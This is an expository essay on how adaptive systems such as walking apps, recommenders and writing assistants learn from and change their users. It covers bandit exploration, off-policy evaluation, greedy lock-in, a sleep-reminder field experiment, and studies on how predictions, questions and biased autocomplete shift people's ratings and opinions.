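# Personalisation and User Autonomy in Adaptive Systems

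## How adaptive systems personalise and why autonomy is at stake

An adaptive system is software that changes its behaviour towards a user according to what it has learned about them, which is called personalisation. Online shops reorder their product listings, video services choose what to put on a viewer's home page, and fitness apps pick which reminder to send and when. Conversational assistants now personalise too. OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory in 2025 so that it could draw on past conversations, and in 2026 Google connected Gemini to its users' mail, photos and searches, according to *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, from the think tank ITIF. Personalisation is often useful, but it also gives whoever runs the software more influence over what a person sees and does. That influence bears on the person's autonomy, meaning their capacity to form, examine and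 act on aims that are their own.

A walking app might send its user one of two prompts each morning. Prompt A shows how many steps she took yesterday, and prompt B suggests a walk in a nearby park. One may get her out of the house while the other does nothing or annoys her. The app's makers don't know which, and she may not either. They could pick one prompt for everybody, but to personalise, they have to find out which one works for her.

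### The user model and the loop

Jameson (2007), in *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, divided the work of an adaptive system into two processes. In user model acquisition, the system uses information about a person to infer a user model. This model estimates her preferences, abilities or likely responses, and usually covers only a narrow range of her characteristics. In user model application, which most later writers call adaptation, the system uses the model to choose its behaviour. Jameson's example was Amazon, which inferred a customer's interests from purchases and ratings and then recommended products to match. He distinguished adaptive systems from adaptable ones, which the user changes herself by choosing options.

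In the walking app, the user model could be as small as two numbers, her average step count on days with prompt A and her average on days with prompt B. The app adapts by using these averages to choose each morning's prompt. It sends A, she walks or she doesn't, and her step count updates the model, which the app then uses to choose tomorrow's prompt. The model therefore records only how she behaves under the prompts the app happened to send, not how she behaves in general.

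Each prompt is an intervention, meaning any system action that changes what the user sees, is asked or is prompted to do. The system's policy is the rule that picks the intervention, given what the system has learned so far. "Always send A" is a policy, and so is "send whichever prompt has the higher average".

That second policy can get stuck. Suppose A goes out first, on a fine day, and she walks a bit more than usual. B goes out next, it rains, and she stays in. From then on the app sends A every morning and B's average never changes, however good B might have been. To fix this, the app must sometimes send B even though A looks better, partly to learn B's effect. This is called exploration. A learning problem in which a system repeatedly picks one option and sees only that option's result is called a bandit, after the slot machine. Zhu, Dallal and colleagues (2021) used bandits in an exercise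 app, and they acknowledge in *Personalization Paradox in Behavior Change Apps* that finding the best option for a person means showing her others that may be worse.

The simplest way to explore is called epsilon-greedy. On most days the app sends the prompt with the best estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks at random from all the prompts. With two prompts and ε at 0.1, the app sends the one that looks worse on one day in twenty, or about three times in two months. Three days of step counts are very little evidence, so an app can explore more often or pool what it learns across many people.

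Google researchers pooled data across people in PEARL, a trial on Fitbit users and the nearest real counterpart of the walking app. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a bandit that chose each day among twelve options, made up of six message themes at two times of day. It used the user's age, survey answers, recent walking and feedback on earlier messages. The score for each choice was (y − y₀)/y₀, where y is the number of steps in the 24 hours after the message and y₀ is that user's normal count from the month before the study. Every week the team retrained the policy on the accumulated data of everyone receiving its messages, so one person's poor response to a prompt helped to determine which prompts other people got.

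### Why learning means acting on the user

The app can give the user the benefit of personalisation only if its model captures how she responds to each prompt, and it needs trials to learn this. The trials create the conflict with autonomy, because even a trial meant only to collect data affects her. She may go for a walk she had not planned, or feel nagged and turn her notifications off.

A system doesn't always need to experiment on a user to adapt to her. Jameson describes an IBM tool for older computer users that adjusted how long a key must be held down before it starts repeating. The tool estimated the right delay from the person's ordinary typing. Asking the user can also work, although Jameson points out that she may not know which delay suits her. Someone who receives prompts to walk may be no better at predicting which prompt would work on her. Experimenting is most clearly needed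 when the system must predict how someone will respond to something she hasn't encountered.

Designers of health apps build in such trials from the start. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes ADAPT, a planned study of 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients that begins with about a week of data collection. In the following week, the app randomises its activity suggestions with probability one half, and personalisation then begins for roughly half of the patients. In the DIAMANTE trial, whose patients had diabetes and symptoms of depression, each patient likewise started with a randomly selected text message (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*).

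Personalisation can support autonomy as well as threaten it. Someone who installs a walking app presumably wants to walk more, so a prompt that works helps her act on her own aim. Hutmacher and Appel (2022) reviewed studies of news feeds, music streaming and online dating, and concluded that personalisation can relieve people of choice overload but may endanger their well-being where the process is opaque and they have no active part in it. The concern is greater if the same methods select a person's news, or if they maximise viewing time rather than something she would endorse. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about what she would lose. *Autonomy and Algorithms* (Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues, 2025) identifies accounts of autonomy based on freedom of choice, on authenticity and on responsiveness.

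### The name "personalisation paradox"

Jarno Koponen named the conflict in a 2015 TechCrunch article, whose central passage Ontañón and Zhu quote in *The Personalization Paradox* (2021). Koponen wrote that personalisation is supposed to fit your digital experience to your interests, but that it also serves "to shape you, to influence you and guide your everyday choices". He was concerned that users see fewer options and so have less agency.

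Ontañón and Zhu kept the name and gave it a more technical meaning. In their analysis, the paradox is a conflict between modelling, which is meant to capture a person's preferences, and adaptation, which changes the setting in which she expresses them. They imagine a film service whose model wrongly records that a viewer likes only science fiction. The service shows her nothing else, so she watches science fiction, which seems to confirm the mistake. They call this a self-reinforcing loop. The model might also have been right at first, until seeing so much science fiction made her want documentaries and turned her into a moving target. Apps designed to change behaviour have this second problem by design, because any success makes their user models out of date.

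Koponen describes a loss to the user, while Ontañón and Zhu describe a loss of accuracy that is mainly a problem for the designer. Both losses occur because the system acts on the person it is measuring, but restoring the model's accuracy does not by itself undo the user's loss.

Marketing researchers use "personalisation paradox" differently, as short for the privacy-personalisation paradox, in which personalisation leaves people feeling vulnerable and less likely to adopt a service. Ontañón and Zhu cite a 2015 article by Elizabeth Aguirre and colleagues for this meaning and set it aside. The distinction matters in practice because a walking app could keep every record on the user's phone, which would answer most worries about privacy, and still run trials on her every morning.

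### What personalisation is worth

Ending experiments on users would be the obvious way to resolve the conflict if personalisation did little for them, but field experiments mostly find gains. The size of those gains depends heavily on what is measured. In *Measuring the Impact of Online Personalisation*, Zanker, Rook and Jannach (2019) reported that personalised recommendations often drew around 35% more clicks than simple lists of popular items, whereas sales at one mobile game shop rose by 3 to 4%. They also warned that clicks can rise because a link is catchy or misleading, in which case the extra clicks come from annoyed users.

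*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent estimate of how recommendations affect what people watch. The team, mostly Netflix employees, tried to separate what people watch because they like it from what they watch because Netflix recommended it, which is hard because Netflix recommends a title to the people most likely to enjoy it. Their model gives each title a value for each viewer, consisting of a taste component, learned from viewing history, plus a bonus if the title is recommended. They fitted it to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users, with some 7,000 titles on offer, and then simulated what those users would have watched under other recommenders.

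In the simulations, engagement fell by 16% when every user got random titles, by 12% when everyone got the same list of popular ones, and by only 4% under a plain version of matrix factorisation, the personalisation technique Netflix relied on around 2015. This ten-year-old method therefore provided about two thirds of the gain over a popularity list. These figures are modelled, but the team also ran a real experiment that randomly made some categories of title more prominent. The model's predictions of what viewers would switch to correlated at 0.86 with their actual choices.

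Engagement here means the chance that a user plays anything on a given day. An evening the viewer regrets counts the same as one she enjoyed, and Zielnicki and colleagues make no precise claims about welfare. Their method also illustrates the middle step of the conflict, since even estimating the value of personalisation depended on trials. They could separate the effect of users' tastes from the effect of recommendations only because Netflix's system already explores at random.

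Retail experiments give better evidence of whether personalisation benefits people. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a two-year experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, which randomly assigned 9 million consumers to personalised product rankings or a list of bestsellers. Consumers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Keeping a product is better evidence of a good match than clicking on it. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at Alibaba that also suggests a benefit but is harder to interpret. Clicks and sales dropped very sharply when personal data was removed from the home-page recommendations of 555,800 customers. According to Korganbekova and Zuber, that test lasted only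 seven hours, which left customers no time to adjust.

*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* tries to estimate welfare itself, using data from a large randomised experiment at an online retailer. It finds that personalised rankings substantially raise consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond the price they pay, even though the retailer's algorithm gives some weight to profit. This is probably the strongest evidence that shoppers themselves gain. Its weakness, which matters for autonomy, is that this kind of surplus is inferred from people's choices. If a ranking can change what shoppers want, their choices under that ranking are poor evidence of whether it benefits them.

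In health, the outcome is at least something most users signed up for. But the trials often don't separate the effect of prompts from the effect of personalising them. In *NudgeRank* (2024), 84,764 users of a health app got daily personalised nudges for twelve weeks and walked 6.17% more than users who got none. Generic nudges might have done as well. DIAMANTE did include a group with randomly selected messages. Over 24 weeks, daily steps rose by 19% among patients whose messages the bandit chose, by 1.6% with random messages and by 3.9% with only a weekly question about mood. But the analysis included only 168 patients, and the bandit skipped the motivational text 9% of the time, against 24% in the random group, so some of the benefit may have come from sending more messages.

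PEARL avoids that problem, because all three groups that received prompts got exactly one a day. Lee and colleagues enrolled 13,463 people and analysed the 7,711 who met the entry criteria and had enough step data. After one month the bandit group had gained 296 more daily steps than people with no prompts, 218 more than people with random prompts and 238 more than people whose prompts followed a fixed rule based on an entry survey. The gain over random prompts was roughly 4% of this group's normal daily steps. By the second month the lead over random prompts had shrunk to 147 steps and the lead over the survey rule to 135, and only the lead over no prompts was still statistically significant. The second month was the trial's primary endpoint, so the evidence that personalising the prompts adds a lasting benefit is weak. The survey rule, which used people's stated barriers to exercise and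 never adjusted to how they responded to the prompts, did no better than random prompts in either month.

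## Why watching users does not reveal what would help them

The PEARL team could measure what personalised prompts added because it had assigned people to groups at random. Most companies that run adaptive systems hold far larger records of ordinary use, but these don't remove the need for trials, because each record covers only one of the things the system could have done. If a walking app sends a user prompt A on a Tuesday, it logs the date, the prompt and her step count. It can't observe how many steps she would have taken that day with prompt B. It can only estimate that number from other days when it sent her B, or from other people who received B.

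Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, separates the logging policy, which produced the data, from the target policy, which an analyst wants to assess. Questions about the target policy are counterfactual because they concern what would have happened if the system had made different choices. The analyst can't go back and change those choices, so whether they can answer such questions from a fixed log depends on how the two policies relate.

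### Overlap

Suppose the app has been picking at random, sending A on 90% of days and B on 10%, and its designers want to know how "always send B" would do. They can ignore the A days and count each B day ten times. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the general formula, known as inverse propensity scoring. Write π₀(a|s) for the logging policy's chance of taking action a in state s, where the state is whatever the system takes into account, such as the weather or the user's recent walking. Write π(a|s) for the target policy's chance. With n entries in the log and rᵢ for the outcome of entry i, the estimated value of the target policy is

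(1/n) Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|sᵢ)

For "always send B", the ratio is 1/0.1 = 10 on B days and 0 on A days. The estimate is right on average as long as the following condition holds, which statisticians call overlap, positivity or full support:

for every state s and action a, if π(a|s) > 0, then π₀(a|s) > 0

So if the new policy can take action a in state s, the old one must have had a positive chance of doing so.

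Now suppose the old policy was "always send A". The log contains no B days and every A day gets a weight of zero, so the estimate for "always send B" is zero however good B is. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) also describes this case. The estimate is also too low for a policy that mixes A and B. Say A gets the user out walking with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.7. Choosing between them by coin toss would succeed 60% of the time, but the formula gives each A day a weight of one half and returns 0.25. The missing 0.35 is B's contribution, half of 0.7. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, in general, the estimate leaves out the target policy's expected reward from actions the old policy never took. Logging more A days would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

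A better weighting scheme wouldn't help either, because weights multiply the outcomes in the log, and B has none. If B's true success rate were 0.1 instead of 0.7, an app that always sends A would have produced the same log, so no calculation on that log alone can distinguish the two cases.

The error can also make an untried action look better than it is. Sachdeva and colleagues imagine outcomes scored from −1 (worst) to 0 (best). A good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, but the bad one makes 60% of its choices among actions that the old policy never took. If those actions all score −1, they account for −0.6 of the bad policy's value. The formula leaves out this −0.6, so it rates both policies at −0.1.

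Designers can limit the damage in several ways. They can forbid untried actions, but then the app can never switch to B. They can fill the gap with predicted outcomes, perhaps from similar people who did get B, but then the answer depends on how accurate the predictions are. They can also consider only policies that rarely choose untried actions, which Sachdeva and colleagues found particularly effective at producing good policies. Designers also commonly drop the cases without overlap, but as *DOLCE* (2025) notes, this usually changes the population that the answer describes. If the app never sent B in the rain, dropping rainy days leaves an estimate for dry days only. All of these methods can make a policy learned from old data safer to use, but they don't measure the effect of B where it was never tried.

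Overlap often fails for only some users or situations. A film service with a huge catalogue may give most titles no chance of reaching a given viewer. If the chance is tiny but positive, overlap technically holds, but the estimate is still poor because a few entries carry very large weights. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) notes that causal conclusions from such sparse data require extra smoothing or modelling assumptions.

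Overlap isn't enough either. If the user gets the park suggestion only when she opens the app, she may be opening it on days when she already feels like a walk, and the suggestion will look more effective than it is. Rawat describes this as the standard difficulty with observational data, where choices are often correlated with unrecorded causes of the outcome. Having the app choose at random whether to send the suggestion removes this problem and also provides overlap.

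### How a greedy system abandons the better prompt

An adaptive system can have the same problem even though it produces its own data as it learns. If it always picks the option with the highest average so far, which computer scientists call a greedy policy, it can get stuck on a worse option, as the walking app did after one rainy day. The resulting loss can be calculated from the probabilities above.

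The app tries each prompt once and then follows the averages, tossing a coin if they are equal.

| First try of A | First try of B | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | The app sends A for good |
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | The app sends B for good |
| Fails | Fails | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | The app picks at random until one prompt succeeds, then keeps to it |
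| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | The averages shift for a while, and the app can settle on either |

In the top row, B's average is zero and can change only if the app sends B again. The app never does, because A has had one success, which keeps its average above zero. From then on the user loses 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 successes per prompt, or about 200 over 1,000 prompts. This happens to 15% of users, so the average loss across all users is about 30 successes per 1,000 prompts. Bad luck in the other rows adds to this. For example, when both first tries fail, the app ends up sending only A in five cases out of twelve, which adds about another 12 to the average loss.

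Regret is the total benefit a system loses by not always choosing the best option. Here it grows in proportion to the number of prompts, so 30 lost successes after 1,000 prompts become 300 after 10,000. A system that kept learning would lose less and less per prompt.

Trying each prompt several times before following the averages helps, but less than one might expect. After ten tries of each, A would still be ahead about 12% of the time. A's average may later drop below B's, so the lead is no longer certain to be permanent, but it can be. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that counting only the cases where the better option fails on every opening try badly understates the danger, since ordinary bad luck is enough. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) reports earlier proofs that greedy learning can get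 stuck with substantial probability even when it starts from many samples.

Users' own experiments may not be enough to find what helps them. Someone using a chatbot might try a few ways of asking for a CV, keep the best and share it with others. Banihashem and colleagues model this as a sequence of self-interested people who each see everyone's earlier results and make a few choices between two options. Each person may experiment a little to improve their own next few choices. Even so, there is always some chance that the group permanently abandons the better option, and average regret grows in proportion to time. They acknowledge that the model is very stylised, but it weakens the case for relying on users to explore on their own.

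A real counterargument is that most apps don't run forever. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) keeps the greedy rule but scores each option as (successes + α)/(tries + β), which is like giving it some imaginary results at the start. With α and β both set to 2, a failed first try leaves B with a score of 2/3. A's score starts at 1 and drifts down towards its true rate of 0.5, so at some point the app goes back to B. In simulations, well-tuned versions of this rule matched or beat leading algorithms that explore on purpose. The app can still get stuck, but rarely enough that over a limited period the benefit of exploring less outweighs the harm. For the user, though, this differs little from deliberate exploration, because the rule works by sending B again after B has failed.

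### Self-reinforcing loops

The makers of a stuck app often can't detect the problem by comparing its predictions with what users do. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, explain why with the idea of a decoy, a wrong model that is right about the option it recommends. Suppose the app's model gives A a success rate of 0.5, which is correct, and B a success rate of 0.3, which is badly wrong. The app sends A, and month after month the user walks half the time, as predicted. Because the app never sends B, its makers get no data that would reveal the mistake.

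Slivkins and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many possible models, greedy learning is reliable only when learning the true value of any inferior option is enough to show that it's inferior. An inferior option that fails this test is a decoy, and greedy learning has a positive, though possibly very small, chance of getting stuck on it. A good record of accurate predictions is therefore weak evidence that the system has found what suits a person.

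The film service that mistook a viewer for a pure science-fiction fan is in the same position. Ontañón and Zhu, who gave that example, also cite an experiment by Kenneth Arnold and colleagues in which predictive text suggestions led people to write shorter and more predictable sentences. That loop is worse than the walking app's because the suggestions change the behaviour they are supposed to predict. In their own exercise app, which lets users compare their step counts with other people's, Ontañón and Zhu included profiles that did not fit the predicted preference so that users could contradict it.

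Assistants built on language models can start with wrong assumptions before they have any data about the user, because an option's name already suggests how good it is. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three fairly small models choose repeatedly among three options, in one version as a clothing recommender. They measured regret from 0 (always choosing the best item) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the items had meaningless names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.16 and 0.15, about the same as a standard exploration algorithm, while OLMo-3.1-32B scored 0.47. When the descriptions made the worst item sound best, regret rose to 0.86 for Qwen, 0.56 for Gemini and 0.91 for OLMo. The appealing item did give some reward, and the models tended to stay with it and miss the better ones. They explored much more when the rewards were negative. Austin and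 colleagues ran each condition only ten times, and larger models may do better.

Models can fixate on one option even without suggestive names. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), older models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 chose between two equally good options. They nearly always began with the same one, and early wins led them to keep choosing it. Their total winnings were close to what random choice would earn, so no one could have detected the habit from the scores alone.

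### The sleep-reminder experiment

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms may show what happens when something interrupts such a loop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign meant to get people off the app at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform has more than 400 million daily users and serves the average user about 400 videos a day, so it could test the campaign on a large scale.

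The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment and left the rest as controls. Its recommender normally scores each video for each user and shows the videos with the highest scores. For treated users, between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small constant to the score of any sleep reminder until one appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues sampled 100,000 users from each group, all active on the first day. About 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the controls.

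Use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% in the treated group, and total use rose by 2.18%. These figures average over everyone assigned to the treatment, most of whom never saw a reminder. If the whole effect came from people who saw a reminder only because of the boost, their late-night use nearly doubled. Two checks suggest that the boost had an effect only where one was expected. People who never opened the app at night during the experiment showed no change, and viewing of live streams, which the boosted feed doesn't control, didn't change either.

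After the campaign ended, late-night use in the treated group was still 6.9% higher in the first week and 3.6% higher in the eighth. Total use stayed about 0.8 to 1% higher for six weeks, though some weekly estimates were only marginally significant, and then became indistinguishable from the controls'.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender had underestimated some users' taste for celebrity content. Let m₀ be its current estimate of that taste and θ the true value. New data move the estimate to

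m = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ

where ω, between 0 and 1, is larger the more informative the data are. Changing the recommendation policy has a cost, so the platform does it only if the estimate has moved by more than some threshold Δ. Smaller movements fall in what Luo and colleagues call the inaction zone, and the old policy stays in place.

As an illustration, let m₀ be 0.2, θ be 0.6 and Δ be 0.1. The recommender seldom shows this user celebrity clips, so routine data are weak. With ω at 0.1, the estimate moves by 0.04, which is less than Δ, so the policy stays the same. The greedy walking app was stuck because it had no new data on B, whereas this recommender gets a little routine data, but never enough to trigger a change. The campaign, which Luo and colleagues call forced exploration, shows her a clip she would not otherwise have seen, and her response is more informative. With ω at 0.5, the estimate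 moves by 0.2, the platform updates its policy, and she gets more of this content even after the boost has ended.

### Did the recommender learn, or did the viewers change?

The inaction zone is an assumption of the model that nobody observed, and Luo and colleagues say its threshold doesn't correspond to anything measurable in the platform's software. Their case for it depends on the pattern of effects and on whether other explanations fit that pattern equally well.

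Novelty is the easiest explanation to set aside, because the extra viewing continued for weeks after the reminders ended and the rest of the feed changed too. If people had simply enjoyed seeing a celebrity tell them to go to bed, the extra viewing should have centred on the reminders and faded with them. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was about 3.9% larger than in the control group and anime's was 2.5% larger, while the shares for books, cars and farming were smaller.

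Persuasion is harder to rule out. The clips may have worked as advertisements that made people keener on celebrities and anything associated with them. To test this, Luo and colleagues measured changes in what the recommender served separately from changes in how often people watched what they were served. The increase in videos served was larger for categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment. The share of served videos that people watched rose in almost every category, with no significant link to celebrity content. That counts against an advertising effect specific to celebrities. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't exclude a general rise in enthusiasm for the app, but the flat figures for live streams make one less likely.

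Other details fit the learning explanation less well. Users in the control group already received about eight celebrity videos a day, so it's puzzling that the recommender learned so much from one more. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, far less than games did. The model also predicts the largest effect among people who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates peak in that group, but the differences between groups are small relative to their margins of error.

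A simpler account might explain much of the same pattern. The clips may have led some people to stay up late for a few nights, and some of them may have kept doing it. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so the videos it serves at 3 a.m. may differ from those it serves at noon. The overall mix would then shift towards night-time viewing without the recommender discovering any hidden taste. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would have repeated old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed, but a new habit of watching at night could do both. To separate the explanations, the platform could have frozen the recommender's updates for half of the treated users. If late-night use had remained high only in the other half, the recommender's learning would have been responsible.

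The rise in late-night use is well established because of the randomisation. The learning explanation seems plausible to me, and better than novelty or advertising alone, but it is still an inference from outside the system.

If it is right, the experiment has an awkward implication for the walking app. Sending B more often would let the app learn how users respond to B, which is what its makers need to know if a response means going for a walk. On the video platform, a response meant watching. Luo and colleagues' model defines a good match between feed and user by how much the user watches, and by that standard the campaign corrected a mistake. The campaign's stated purpose was to get people to sleep, but what the recommender learned from them kept them up. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could run such campaigns on purpose to uncover tastes their recommenders have missed, and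 acknowledge that this conflicts with using the campaigns to protect users' well-being.

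## How gathering information changes the user

The sleep-reminder experiment did not show whether the recommender had learned about its viewers or changed them. Researchers can get closer to an answer by randomising one small step, such as displaying a predicted rating or asking a question, and measuring people afterwards. They are looking for preference shift, a change over time in what a user wants, whatever the cause. But they can observe only what people say, write and do, any of which can change while preferences stay the same.

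### Exposure

People tend to grow fonder of things they have seen before, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. When a film appears at the top of a viewer's home page, it becomes more familiar to her, but she may also infer that the system predicts she will enjoy it. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* reports a field experiment that Aridor and colleagues ran on the film recommendation site MovieLens to separate the effect of exposure from that of information. For each member, the team randomised how the site treated individual films, and it asked members what they expected of films they hadn't seen. According to Chen, Zheng and Zhu's summary in *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), the recommendations changed members' expectations and, through them, what members watched.

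A viewer can raise her expectations of a film without changing her taste, for example if she has always wanted a good thriller and now believes that this is one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that recommenders change beliefs than that they change tastes.

Choosing an item may change a user's preferences more than seeing it does. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people who had chosen between two options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happened most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. This complicates exploration, because a system has most to learn from new users and unfamiliar items, where people's preferences are probably also weakest.

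### Anchoring

Some film sites show a viewer the rating they predict she will give, and later ask for her actual rating. If the prediction influences her answer, the site is partly measuring its own output. Cosley, Lam and colleagues tested this in *Is seeing believing?* (2003) by having people re-rate films while looking at predictions, some of which the researchers had raised or lowered. Ratings moved towards the displayed prediction whether or not it was accurate. However, the participants were remembering films they had seen earlier, so the prediction may just have filled gaps in their memory.

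In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) avoided that problem by giving people something new to watch. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five. Some first saw a made-up prediction of either 4.5 or 1.5 stars. People who saw the high prediction gave an average rating of 3.48, compared with 2.78 for those who saw the low one and 3.22 for those who saw none. The standardised difference between the high and low groups (the gap divided by the typical spread of individual ratings) was 0.71, which researchers usually count as a medium to large effect.

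Other people saw the prediction only after the episode had finished, and it moved their ratings about as much. It changed the rating they gave, and perhaps their judgement of what they had just seen, but it can't have changed how much they enjoyed watching. People also didn't copy the number blindly. When the experimenters described the recommender as an early version still in testing, the gap between ratings given after high and low predictions shrank to a quarter of a star and was no longer statistically significant.

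A second experiment, which used a working recommender, is more reassuring. People who saw its unaltered predictions gave about the same ratings, relative to those predictions, as people who saw none. But ratings still differed between people shown predictions raised by 1.5 stars and people shown predictions lowered by as much, with a standardised difference of 0.53. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each extra star in the displayed prediction raised their rating by about 0.35 stars on average.

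An honest prediction can be wrong, and the same pull then makes it look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars and the site predicts 4. If films work like the jokes, she gives it about 3.35. The site records an error of 0.65 stars when its real error was a full star, and it stores 3.35 as her opinion. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes how such ratings contaminate the data and worsen later recommendations. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, the abstract of a research talk, reports that displayed recommendations also changed how much people were willing to pay, which is harder to dismiss as careless use of a rating scale.

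### Asking

Elicitation, which means learning preferences by asking the user directly, can also change what she does, though it seems gentler than running trials on her. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 published tests and found an average standardised effect of 0.24. The effect was larger for students and for behaviours that were easy or socially desirable.

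Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, later pooled 43 randomised trials with more than 104,000 people and found a smaller effect of 0.06. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Six of the trials were preregistered, so the researchers had committed to their methods before collecting data. The effect in these six was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.09 in the other 37. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on the review by Wood and colleagues, had already argued that the case for using questions to improve public health was limited.

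The effect was probably partly an artefact of weak studies, but the preregistered trials also dealt mostly with behaviour other than exercise. In the largest, almost 40,000 people got a letter about bowel cancer screening, and about half of the letters came with a questionnaire. Others concerned organ donation, drinking and health checks. Answering a posted questionnaire once is quite unlike answering an app that asks every morning about walking. The five exercise studies that Miles and colleagues included gave an effect of 0.21, but they covered only about 1,200 people, and no trial since the previous review had tested exercise on its own. The best guess is that a walking app's questions would increase walking slightly, but the evidence for this is old and limited.

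Being asked questions may change patients' behaviour more than it changes the general public's. Long, Huberts and colleagues (2025), in *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes*, found that questionnaires made patients about 17% more likely to do things such as attend a check-up or get vaccinated. They could pool only seven articles, whose results varied a lot.

It's also unclear why questions work. One theory is that a question brings an existing attitude to mind. If so, it would remind the walker of an aim she already had without shifting her preferences. Wood and colleagues found little support for this theory or for the main alternatives.

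A question may create a preference where there was none. Kanwal and Tran point to experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they read how many patients survived it, but not when they read how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. People's preferences can also reverse depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If someone works out her answer only when asked, the system has no earlier preference to recover.

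At least for films, people seem to have definite preferences before a system asks about them. MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they said they hadn't seen, and Chen and colleagues compared these guesses with ratings the members gave at least a day later. The correlation was 0.69. Members may have known their own taste, or they may have stuck to the number they had already given. But some members had rated a film years earlier and then reported it as unseen, and their new guesses correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings, which the question couldn't have influenced. The similarity of the two figures suggests that the question mostly revealed preferences rather than creating them, although some of these members may have half remembered the film. Members also ignored 98.8% of the prompts, so those who answered may have been unusually sure of their tastes.

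### Suggestion

A writing assistant makes suggestions while the user is still working out what she wants to say. In the predictive-text experiment by Arnold and colleagues, people wrote shorter and more predictable sentences. Researchers have more recently studied the effect on opinions. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those given an AI assistant biased for or against social media were twice as likely as people without AI help to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

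*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and standardised testing while an autocomplete system gave them slanted suggestions. Their attitudes moved about half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, even when they didn't accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions had a stronger effect than giving people ready-written arguments.

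According to Digital Watch, the researchers explain this by saying that users effectively write the slanted views themselves, and that people can persuade themselves by writing. This can't be the whole explanation if people who rejected the text shifted their views too. Perhaps an argument carries more weight when people read it while writing a sentence than when they read it in a list, or perhaps they adopted the idea and rejected only the wording.

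The researchers slanted these assistants on purpose, so the experiments don't show how much an ordinary assistant changes its users' opinions. But a personalised assistant could become slanted by accident. If its user model wrongly recorded that a user favours the death penalty, its suggestions might lean that way and so might her writing, which would then seem to confirm the mistake. She probably wouldn't notice, since most participants in the experiments didn't recognise the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people before or after the task made no difference.

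### The moving-target problem

All these effects can cause the moving-target problem that Ontañón and Zhu identified, in which the user model describes the person as she was before the system acted.

Suppose the walking app finds in January that prompt B adds 500 steps to a user's day, and sends B every morning. By March she may be walking to the park out of habit, with or without a prompt. Or she may have become so used to B that she swipes it away. In either case, the January average no longer applies. The app could give more weight to recent days, but its estimates would then rest on fewer days and be less precise. To make up for that, it would have to run more trials, which might change her again.

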